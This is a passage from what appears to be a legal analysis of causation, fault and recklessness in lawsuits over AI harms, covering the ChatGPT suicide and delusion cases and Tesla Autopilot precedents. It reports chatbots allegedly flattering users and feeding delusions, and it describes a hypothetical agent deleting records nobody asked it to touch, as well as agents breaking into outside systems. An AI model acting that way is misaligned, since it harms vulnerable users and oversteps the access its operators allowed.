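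Other plaintiffs survived and say that ChatGPT drove them into delusions. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, allege that months of manipulation left them with psychosis. They have to prove that a chatbot can cause psychosis, and then that it caused theirs. OpenAI could reply that people who are already becoming ill are drawn into very long conversations. Dated logs would help show which came first. If a user's messages were ordinary until an update made the model more flattering, and changed soon afterwards, the claim is much stronger than if the user wrote the first strange message. Unlike the families of users who died, Hill and Works can also testify first-hand about what they believed and why.

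On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', for joint management and paused them until the court system assigned a single judge, according to his order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The reported rulings deal with procedure. As of early 2026, the Raines' court had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to an overview on the legal site Mondaq, and no public report since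 then describes a ruling on causation.

### When the user attacks someone else

One of the grouped cases arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. The suit names Microsoft as well as OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) described it as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. A related federal suit is also going ahead. The federal judge decided only that the two cases were different enough to proceed in parallel, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

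The estate argues that the chatbot changed what Soelberg believed. The logs could support this if they show that he named his mother as an enemy only after ChatGPT suggested it. They would weaken the claim if they show that he was already convinced of this before the conversations, or that other people were telling him the same thing.

Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting has a harder factual problem. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to use the guns, but OpenAI can answer that the manufacturer's manual does too. If anyone could find the same instructions in a minute, the shooting would probably have happened without the chatbot's help. Her stronger argument is that a human reviewer would have read the conversations and called the police. For that to have prevented the attack, the reviewer had to recognize the threat, the police had to act on the report, and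 their action had to stop the shooter. If the chances of those steps were 80%, 70% and 70%, each would be likely, but the chance of all three would be only about 39%. Even police action may not prevent an attack; in *Tarasoff*, the police had Poddar in custody and let him go. Joshi therefore needs evidence about these steps, such as how OpenAI handled similar threats and what the local police did with comparable reports.

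Joshi is better placed on proximate cause, because a crime does not automatically break the chain of causation. In *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a suit against a rental company after a thief stole a car left with its keys in the ignition and injured someone. The thief's crime did not protect the company if the theft was foreseeable. Joshi has to persuade the court that someone using a chatbot for a mass shooting is as foreseeable as someone stealing a car with its keys in it. Foreseeability will depend on what OpenAI knew about violent users before April 2025.

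The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe can offer a simpler comparison. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep her alleged stalker's account blocked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If the harassment decreased while the account was blocked, that would be some evidence that an earlier block would have protected her. If he moved to another chatbot and continued harassing her, OpenAI would have a good argument that blocking him earlier would not have helped.

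### When an agent acts with no one asking it to

An AI agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, can do damage directly. For example, an agent tidying a company's server might delete business records that nobody told it to touch. No later human act breaks the chain of causation, and it doesn't matter that information was freely available, because the agent deleted the records itself.

Proving factual cause then depends on the logs of the agent's actions and permissions. They should show which files the agent could reach, whether it asked for confirmation and whether anyone approved. Engineers can also rerun the task with a confirmation step added. If the agent stops and asks in 95 runs out of 100, and the owner would have said no, the missing step very probably caused the loss. The plaintiff doesn't need to explain why the agent deleted the files. Developers often can't explain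 such behavior either, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in an essay quoted in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The company's main defence is that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour. Under the Restatement's approach, only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, so the defence is weak if earlier tests produced similar deletions or if the company gave the agent permission to delete. The defence is stronger if an agent deployed to sort invoices breaks into a stranger's network, though less so after 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems. In California, since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although it can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

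### What Section 230 and the First Amendment may block

A plaintiff who proves causation may still lose to a federal defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". For example, it protects a forum from a suit over what its members post. A company loses this protection if it helped to create the harmful material, even in part. The Ninth Circuit has read this to include contributing materially to what makes the content unlawful.

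Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the Section 230 defence fails for ChatGPT because OpenAI is itself the publisher of the output. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a blog by the law firm Houston Harbaugh, treats the question as open but notes that generative systems arguably produce the expression themselves. OpenAI has raised Section 230 against the Raines, according to *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* on the news aggregator Particle.news. The argument that a model only recombines what other people wrote works for a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word, but not for one that composes a new reply to a suicidal teenager. Section 230 is even less useful against a claim that an agent deleted files, because that claim has nothing to do with publishing.

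The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and the record company. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were not directed at producing an imminent suicide, and it also found the death unforeseeable. OpenAI can argue that philosophical conversation with a teenager is just as protected. But Osbourne sang to the general public without knowing who was listening, while ChatGPT allegedly replied to one boy who had told it he was thinking of killing himself. In *Weirum*, the radio station also invoked free speech and lost, because the claim concerned the danger its contest had created.

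Plaintiffs try to avoid both defences by attacking the design, such as memory that encourages dependence, rather than particular sentences. This has worked against other technology companies. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to treat social media platforms as products but allowed a negligence claim to proceed despite defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment. However, causation is harder to prove in a design claim. If Adam's parents may not rely on the content of the replies, they have to show that memory or flattery contributed to his death, rather than point to a reply about methods.

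### Dividing the fault

When several parties are proved to have caused an injury, the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. In 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash. In the Raines' case, OpenAI has pleaded comparative fault, according to Particle.news. This rule reduces a victim's compensation by his own share of the fault. Juries judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age. Some courts also refuse to count suicide as the victim's fault if the defendant, such as a psychiatric hospital, was responsible for preventing it.

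State law can affect what a family recovers more than the jury's division of fault does. Suppose a user dies, the loss is $10 million, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on the company and 60% on the user. In California, his family recovers $4 million. In Florida, it recovers nothing on a negligence claim, because since 2023 the state has barred recovery for anyone more than half responsible for his own injury. In the few states that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, the claim would fail even if the user were only 1% at fault.

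Now suppose the user attacked a stranger, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the company and 70% on the attacker, who has no money. In California, the victim can collect all of the economic loss from the company but only 30% of the other damages, for a total of $4.4 million of the $10 million. Florida law ordinarily makes each defendant pay only its own share, but in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, the state's supreme court refused to let a negligent business shift fault to an intentional criminal. The legislature has since reversed that rule for property owners, but an AI company would not be sued as one, so it could still owe the full $10 million. Florida is therefore a good place to sue over a user's crime, although it is a poor place to sue over a user's suicide.

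### How mock jurors divided fault

Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which they can't do because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave each of them two of four short scenarios:

- Criminals clone a voice from the victim's TikTok videos and fake a kidnapping.
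- A user asks an AI for a weight-loss plan and gives it to a friend with kidney problems.
- An editor puts an author's manuscript into an AI system, and it leaks.
- An agent deletes business data without checking. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In the last phase, the researchers taught them legal rules for turning fault into money, and a calculator showed the dollar amounts each division would produce.

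Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI at least once. Participants faulted the AI far more often for the leaked manuscript (40% of answers) and the deleted data (37%) than for the kidnapping (16%) or the diet plan (10%).

In the second phase, how often blame shifted to the victim or user depends on the baseline. One participant initially assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer should absorb the AI's share, its own share should rise to 55%. By that measure, some of the blame moved to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But this measure also counts it as a shift when a participant scales up the other three shares proportionally, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. Measured against proportional scaling, blame shifted to the victim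 or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is the better guide to bias against victims, because the higher one assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share.

Few participants changed their minds after learning the financial consequences. Among those taught a rule with a cut-off, such as no compensation for a victim who is half at fault, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the cut-off rules together raised the share of answers on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a clear effect on its own. Some participants who crossed the cut-off gave new factual reasons without mentioning the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. Nguyen and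 colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make negligent deployers and users each liable for a victim's whole recoverable loss.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people sometimes treat an AI as a wrongdoer and that the blame doesn't automatically pass to the company, but it is weak evidence about verdicts. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days and then have to agree with each other, while these participants read a paragraph and answered alone. A real verdict form would not list the AI as a choice. No control group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times, so some of the shift in blame may be people changing their minds. In the kidnapping and diet scenarios, the researchers gave the deployer no causal role, so participants may have been right to shift blame to the user. None of the scenarios involved a suicide, an intentional attack or a company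 that knew of the danger.

### Why worse conduct reaches further consequences

A company that knew of the danger can be liable for more distant harms. Under section 33 of the Restatement (Third), someone who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. Someone who causes harm intentionally or recklessly is also liable for a broader range of harms than a negligent person would be. The range depends on the defendant's moral culpability, the seriousness of the harm threatened and how far the conduct departed from proper care.

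Fairness between the parties justifies holding a reckless defendant liable for a wider range of consequences. Proximate cause protects a person who made a small mistake from ruinous liability for a freak result. That protection is hard to justify for someone who saw a serious danger and went ahead, because the loss must fall on somebody and the victim did nothing wrong. Wider liability also discourages a company from gambling that the worst consequences will be too remote for a court to hold it liable.

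Suppose a chatbot feeds a user's delusions, and he drives into a family because he thinks their car is following him. If the company carelessly overlooked the problem, a judge might find the crash too remote for the company to be liable. If its managers had read reports of delusional users and released the model anyway, a judge would be less likely to find the crash too remote. Intent makes a similar difference under *Tate*, the California suicide case. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the person could have stopped himself. The Adams estate's allegation that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" could therefore, if proved, matter to causation as well as to punitive damages.

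Intent also affects how fault is divided. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), a case about a death during an arrest, the California Supreme Court held that an intentional wrongdoer cannot limit its share of non-economic damages by pointing to other people's fault. Under Section 33, however, even a reckless or intentional wrongdoer is not liable for harm whose risk the conduct did not increase. If lightning had killed the deluded driver on his way to the car, the company would not be liable for his death, whatever its managers knew.

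## Testing for recklessness: what the company knew and what it did

A plaintiff who proves recklessness rather than carelessness may recover for more distant harms and win punitive damages. Under a leading civil test, section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, she must convince the jury of two things. The first is that the company knew of the risk, or knew facts that would have made it obvious to anyone else in its position. The second is that the missing precaution would have been so small a burden, relative to the risk, that leaving it out shows indifference.

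The test for recklessness weighs cost against risk, as the Hand formula does, but the risk must exceed the cost by much more. In the earlier model release example, a $20 million delay would have avoided $40 million of expected loss. A company that skipped the delay was negligent, but sensible people can misjudge a decision that close. If the company knew that a $100,000 filter would have avoided the same $40 million loss and still left it out, the most likely explanation is indifference. The Restatement gives no ratio at which negligence becomes recklessness.

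A company that knows of a danger is reckless only if it also fails to take a precaution that is plainly worth taking. Every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and the developer of a popular chatbot can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it, but that knowledge alone does not make either company reckless.

### Actual awareness and obvious risks

Some tests for recklessness require that the defendant actually knew of the risk. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, sued federal prison officials who had housed her with male prisoners, one of whom, she said, beat and raped her. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials inflict cruel and unusual punishment only if they know of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregard it. An official who should have noticed the danger but didn't is not liable. But if the danger was obvious, jurors may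 infer that the official knew of it.

The US Supreme Court used an objective test in *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007). A federal statute required insurers to tell customers when a credit report had raised their price, and allowed extra damages for wilful violations. Safeco had not told new customers, because it thought a first quotation could not count as an increase. The Court held that "wilful" covers recklessness, which it defined as taking an unjustifiably high risk that is known or obvious. Safeco had misread the statute, but the wording was unclear enough to make its reading reasonable, so it was not reckless. Because the test was objective, it protected Safeco whatever its managers privately believed.

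Suppose 300 users write to a chatbot company about delusions that began after an update, and the messages sit unread in a support queue. Under *Farmer*, the company isn't reckless, because nobody there was aware of the danger. Under an objective test it might be, since the danger of leaving such reports unread is obvious. The Restatement falls between the two, requiring that someone knew the facts but not that they inferred the danger. If a support worker read all 300 messages and filed them without considering what they meant, that would probably be enough, provided her knowledge counts as the company's.

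### Gross negligence in California and Florida

California defines gross negligence by conduct alone. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city-run summer camp after her mother signed a release of negligence claims. The California Supreme Court described gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary standards, and held that a release cannot excuse it in advance. An AI company that relies on a similar clause in its terms of service would face the same objection.

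Attitude also matters under Florida's punitive damages statute. In a suit against Tesla, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) applied a definition that requires conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot for children without safety tests, and nobody there ever considers the risk. A California jury could easily find gross negligence, which would defeat a waiver but not justify punitive damages. A Florida jury would have more trouble finding gross negligence, because it would have to infer indifference from the company's failure to consider the risk. If it made that finding, it could award punitive damages.

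### Evidence that moves a case from careless to reckless

Companies rarely record a decision to ignore a danger, so plaintiffs usually prove recklessness from internal documents and their dates. An internal warning is most useful to plaintiffs if it identified the danger that later caused the injury, reached someone who could act on it and arrived before the release. A test report that a model gives suicidal teenagers instructions for killing themselves is far better evidence than an email saying that the launch feels rushed. An executive's public remark that AI could cause human extinction is poor evidence that he knew of a fault in a particular chatbot.

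Overruled staff can be even better witnesses, because an employee who objects to a release often proposes a remedy and says how long it would take. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that Sam Altman overrode safety objections. To use that allegation, its lawyers need to find out who objected, to what, and what answer they received. An objection alone proves little, since someone at a large company objects to almost every launch. A manager who ordered another test and then went ahead has a much better defense against a claim of recklessness than one who told the employee to stop putting objections in writing.

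Shortened testing, which Vandana Joshi alleges against OpenAI, is more ambiguous evidence. It saves time and money, which suggests a motive, but it also leaves the company knowing less. It is strong evidence of recklessness if the people who shortened the testing knew what the missing weeks would have covered, such as very long conversations, but weak evidence if better tools did the same work faster, as OpenAI maintains.

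Earlier incidents can prove both that a danger was real and that the company had notice of it, if they resemble the plaintiff's case. The company's response often matters more than the number of incidents. A company looks careful if it investigated three similar injuries and changed its product, even if the change did not prevent a fourth, but indifferent if it closed the complaints without reading them.

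The AI system may also provide evidence. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts judge the people responsible for a system by studying how it operates. They would treat its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took, and its predictions as a proxy for their foresight. Using safety features this way fits existing law well. If engineers built a detector for suicidal messages but never connected it to anything, a jury can infer that they knew of the danger and had a way to address it. Predictions are a worse proxy because the usual recklessness tests depend on what people knew or should have known, and a model could calculate that a conversation was likely to end badly without any employee finding out.

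### What defeats a claim of recklessness

Real safeguards, even ones that failed, are good evidence that a company was not indifferent. In *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986), the Florida Supreme Court refused punitive damages over the design of a fuel tank, partly because Chrysler had tested the car and corrected some of its problems. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, relies on that case. It also relies on *American Cyanamid v. Roy* (1986), in which the same court threw out a punitive award against a drug manufacturer that had followed industry guidelines.

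Industry custom is a stronger defence to recklessness than to negligence. A court can find that a whole industry was careless, as Learned Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a company that took the same precautions as its competitors is harder to describe as indifferent. The defence fails if the company knew that the custom was inadequate. It is also less useful to AI developers than to carmakers, because AI development has fewer settled customs.

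A company can't defend itself by pointing to a safeguard it knows doesn't work. In August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For the Raines' claim, it matters whether OpenAI's staff knew this before Adam died in April.

Honest disagreement among experts helps the defence too. The Washington Legal Foundation cites *Ivy v. Ford* (2011), in which a federal appeals court applying Georgia law considered a "bona fide dispute" about whether a carmaker had done enough. AI companies could use this defence widely, because experts disagree about how likely many of the risks are. The defence is weaker if everyone agrees that a cheap precaution would help and disagrees only about how much. The company must also have held the reassuring view when it made the decision. An expert hired after the injury can tell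 the jury that the view was reasonable, but cannot prove that anyone at the company relied on it.

A company's best proof that it was not reckless is a record, made before the release, of the danger, the available precautions and the reasons for its choice. But the plaintiff can also use that record as the main evidence against the company.

### *Grimshaw v. Ford*

In May 1972, Lilly Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at around 30 miles an hour. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail in low-speed collisions. Improvements costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a crash like Gray's.

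The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced sum in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court held that the jury could find conscious disregard of safety, because Ford's managers knew of the danger and postponed the repairs after weighing lives and injuries against profits.

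The jury never saw the memo, featured in many accounts of the case, in which Ford valued a human life at $200,000. Ford had written it for regulators, about fuel leaks when cars roll over. Still, jurors may be disgusted by a company that compares costs and harms, as Hand's formula calls for. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more severely if it had carried out a cost-benefit analysis.

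A company can reduce this danger by recording more than its own costs. An AI developer that releases a medical model with a known error rate can defend its decision more easily if the record compares the patients the errors would hurt with the patients a delay would hurt. A record that weighs injuries against lost revenue risks the treatment Ford received. Different wording would not have helped Ford much, because the repair cost only $15.30.

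### Punitive damages and their limits

California Civil Code section 3294 allows punitive damages if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice means an intent to injure, or "despicable" conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. The legislature added the higher "clear and convincing" standard and the word "despicable" in 1987, so Grimshaw would have a harder case today. A family cannot recover punitive damages for the death itself, but the victim's estate can sometimes recover them on a claim for harm the victim suffered before dying. California also forbids companies to insure against punitive damages, so they must pay them from their own funds.

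The U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer who discovered that his new car had been repainted won $4,000 in compensation and, after an appeal, $2 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few awards above a single-digit ratio will be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, a ratio of one to one may be the most that due process allows.

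In *Diaz v. Tesla*, a case about racial harassment at a factory, a jury awarded $130 million in punitive damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reduced this to $13.5 million, nine times the $1.5 million it allowed in compensation and the most it found the evidence and the Constitution would support. Owen Diaz rejected the reduced award and chose a second trial on damages, where another jury awarded him about $3.2 million in total.

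Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), jurors also may not punish a company directly for injuries to people other than the plaintiff, though they may consider those injuries when judging how bad the conduct was. So one jury can't set a penalty for harm to all of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, but each plaintiff can ask for a separate award. Florida generally bars punitive damages for a course of conduct that another court has already punished, unless the earlier awards were clearly insufficient.

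English courts are far more reluctant to award punitive damages, which they call exemplary damages. Since *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), they have awarded them mainly for oppressive acts by government officials and for wrongs from which the defendant expected to gain more than it would have to pay in compensation. A claimant who proved that an AI company had been reckless would usually receive only compensation, unless she also proved that the company had expected such a gain.

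### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo.

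McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's estate, who also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. She allowed two strict liability claims, over Autopilot's design and its warnings, to go to trial. To win punitive damages, however, the plaintiffs had to prove what Florida courts call a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter.

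Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to decide that question. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. An expert for the plaintiffs wrote that Tesla had the technology to block Autopilot on the road where McGee crashed. The plaintiffs also said that General Motors was already "geofencing" its rival system, Super Cruise, so that drivers could use it only on suitable roads. Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find from this evidence that Tesla had disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profits.

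Lawyers disputed how many other crashes the jury should hear about. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's attempt to exclude other Autopilot accidents. WSHB, a firm writing from the defence side, says she excluded most and admitted only a small set of similar crashes. Both accounts may be partly right, since a judge can refuse to exclude all the accidents and still exclude most of them.

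The trial ended on August 1, 2025. Jurors put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They set compensation at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% came to $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

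The judge had told jurors to consider what Tesla knew, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had, but not to choose a sum that would destroy the company. The punitive award was never likely to do that, since it was about 0.02% of the company's value, which Hanson Bridgett puts at about $1 trillion. The firm's own percentage is a hundred times too low because of an arithmetic error.

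In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had said its failure to produce evidence sooner was an honest mistake. The sanction damages Tesla's credibility, but it concerns Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit, so it is poor evidence of what the company's managers thought about Autopilot before the crash.

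Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on February 20, 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

Part of the appeal concerns whether punitive damages were available. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court had refused to allow them in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, because Autopilot was state of the art and the evidence did not show that Tesla knew it was likely to kill. Bloom distinguished *Banner* as a decision made early in a lawsuit, on less evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation fairly objects to the point about timing, since the plaintiff in *Banner* sought punitive damages only after discovery was complete. The trial judge in *Banner*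 had also noted the similar crash in 2016. Bloom's ruling is stronger where it relies on General Motors' example and Tesla's ability to copy it, because it is hard to call a product "state of the art" when it lacks a safeguard that a competitor already sells.

Tesla's supporters also argue that its designers faced trade-offs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a collision behind it. The groups add that McGee was pressing the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The braking argument is a good reason not to call the absence of that feature reckless, but it doesn't apply to geofencing, the precaution Bloom mainly relied on. McGee may have been more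 at fault than Tesla for the crash, but that doesn't settle whether Tesla was reckless, because Tesla's attitude to a known danger didn't depend on what he did.

The amount of the award looks more vulnerable. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and Tesla says that the parties agreed to such a cap before the trial, as Electrek (2026) reported. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to apply it if it does not throw out the award altogether. The result depends on whether the base is all the compensation or only Tesla's share:

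| Limit | Compensation used as the base | Most that Tesla could owe in punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award as it stands | None applied | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three to one, on all the compensation | $129 million | $387 million, so the award stands | $242.6 million |
| Three to one, on Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One to one, on Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.1 million |

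The plaintiffs want the larger base. The Washington Legal Foundation opposes this, citing *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court measured a punitive award against a smoker's compensation after subtracting her own share of the fault. The plaintiffs can reply that Benavides Leon and Angulo did nothing wrong, and that the reduction in their case was for McGee's fault. Still, it is hard to justify punishing Tesla in proportion to harm that the jury attributed to McGee. The foundation also argues that due process allows only a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. *State Farm* gives some support for that, but the justices qualified the point with "perhaps", and their case was an insurance dispute, which is less serious than a death caused by a danger that a federal agency had warned about.

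### Whether safety testing makes a company more liable

Tesla's exposure to punitive damages came largely from warnings it had received. An AI developer that tests its own models produces such warnings itself. If it finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a plaintiff may be able to use its test report to prove that it knew. A developer that never ran the test has no such report, so lawyers worry that the law of recklessness favors developers that don't look for dangers.

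Suppose a company releases a model with a fault that a $1 million test would reveal and a $5 million repair would remove. Left in place, the fault causes $100 million of harm. If the company tests, finds the fault and ignores it, it could owe $100 million in compensation and, under a three-to-one cap, another $300 million in punitive damages. If it never tests, it owes $100 million at most. If it tests and makes the repair, it spends $6 million and prevents the harm. On these figures, testing leaves the company worse off only if it intends to ignore the results.

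Failing to test can also be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI experts warn of serious misuse and many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility, which makes it hard for a developer to call such misuse unforeseeable. A reasonable developer would therefore have tested for it, so not knowing what the test would have found is no excuse.

A company that avoids a test because it fears the result may be treated as if it had known the result. The U.S. Supreme Court defined this doctrine, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer that it bought in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no U.S. patent markings. The manufacturer then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Court held that someone is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that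 a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it, and it treated this as equivalent to knowledge.

Suppose early results suggest that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, and an executive cancels the full evaluation so that there will be no final report. That would probably be wilful blindness, and the cancellation would help prove it. The doctrine does not apply to a developer that never thought of the test, because it had no suspicion to avoid confirming. Under section 2 of the Restatement, such a developer could still be reckless if it knew other facts that made the danger obvious, such as published results for a very similar model.

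These doctrines remove most, but not all, of the advantage of not knowing about a fault. A plaintiff who argues that the company should have run a test must prove what the test would have found and that the company would have acted on it. A plaintiff who has a test report does not have to prove the first point. A thorough developer also risks being judged in hindsight. If it finds 40 possible faults, repairs 35 and judges the other five too unlikely to delay the release, the jury will hear mostly about the one that caused harm. Each decision may have been reasonable, and the clear and convincing standard gives the company some protection, but it still has to defend its decision to release when its own documents show that it knew of the fault.

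Some companies have lawyers supervise sensitive tests, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the reports out of court. Privilege can protect a confidential request for legal advice, but not the underlying facts, and courts can make engineers testify about faults they know of. Most courts have also declined to create a special privilege for candid self-criticism. A developer gains more by recording why it repaired some faults first, and what it did to limit the others, than by trying to keep its list of known faults secret.

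## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Recklessness and fraud both depend on a state of mind, and a company has none of its own. If a support worker reads 300 messages about users' delusions, a court has to decide whether the worker's knowledge counts as the company's. The answer depends on the country, whether the case is civil or criminal, and sometimes the worker's rank.

### The employee's state of mind

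Respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In a civil case it applies even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. If a delivery driver carelessly runs somebody over on his round, his employer has to pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this rule to crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments, and the company argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The justices upheld the conviction, partly because a law that reached only individuals would have had little effect on the companies that handled most interstate trade.

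To convict a company of a federal crime, prosecutors must prove that an employee committed the offence with the required state of mind, within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior and even disobeying orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction even though the purchasing agent who threatened a supplier with a boycott had violated company policy. A release engineer who knowingly ships a dangerous model to meet a deadline could make an AI company guilty in the same way.

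A related rule of agency law treats a company as knowing what its employees know, if the information matters to their jobs. A support worker's knowledge of complaints counts because handling complaints is her job, but a rumour the company's accountant hears at a party probably doesn't.

An employee's rank matters more when the company faces criminal liability or punitive damages. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states follow on this point, most serious crimes count as the company's only if the board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorized or recklessly tolerated them. Similarly, a company in California generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed or approved the malicious conduct, or knowingly kept on a dangerous employee. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent as someone with substantial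 discretion over company policy, and found that a manager in charge of eight convenience stores qualified.

### Adding up what several employees know

Respondeat superior works badly when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The best-known attempt to solve this problem is the First Circuit's decision in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 from one branch, using several cheques each time, each for less than $10,000. Federal rules required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it reported none of these until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

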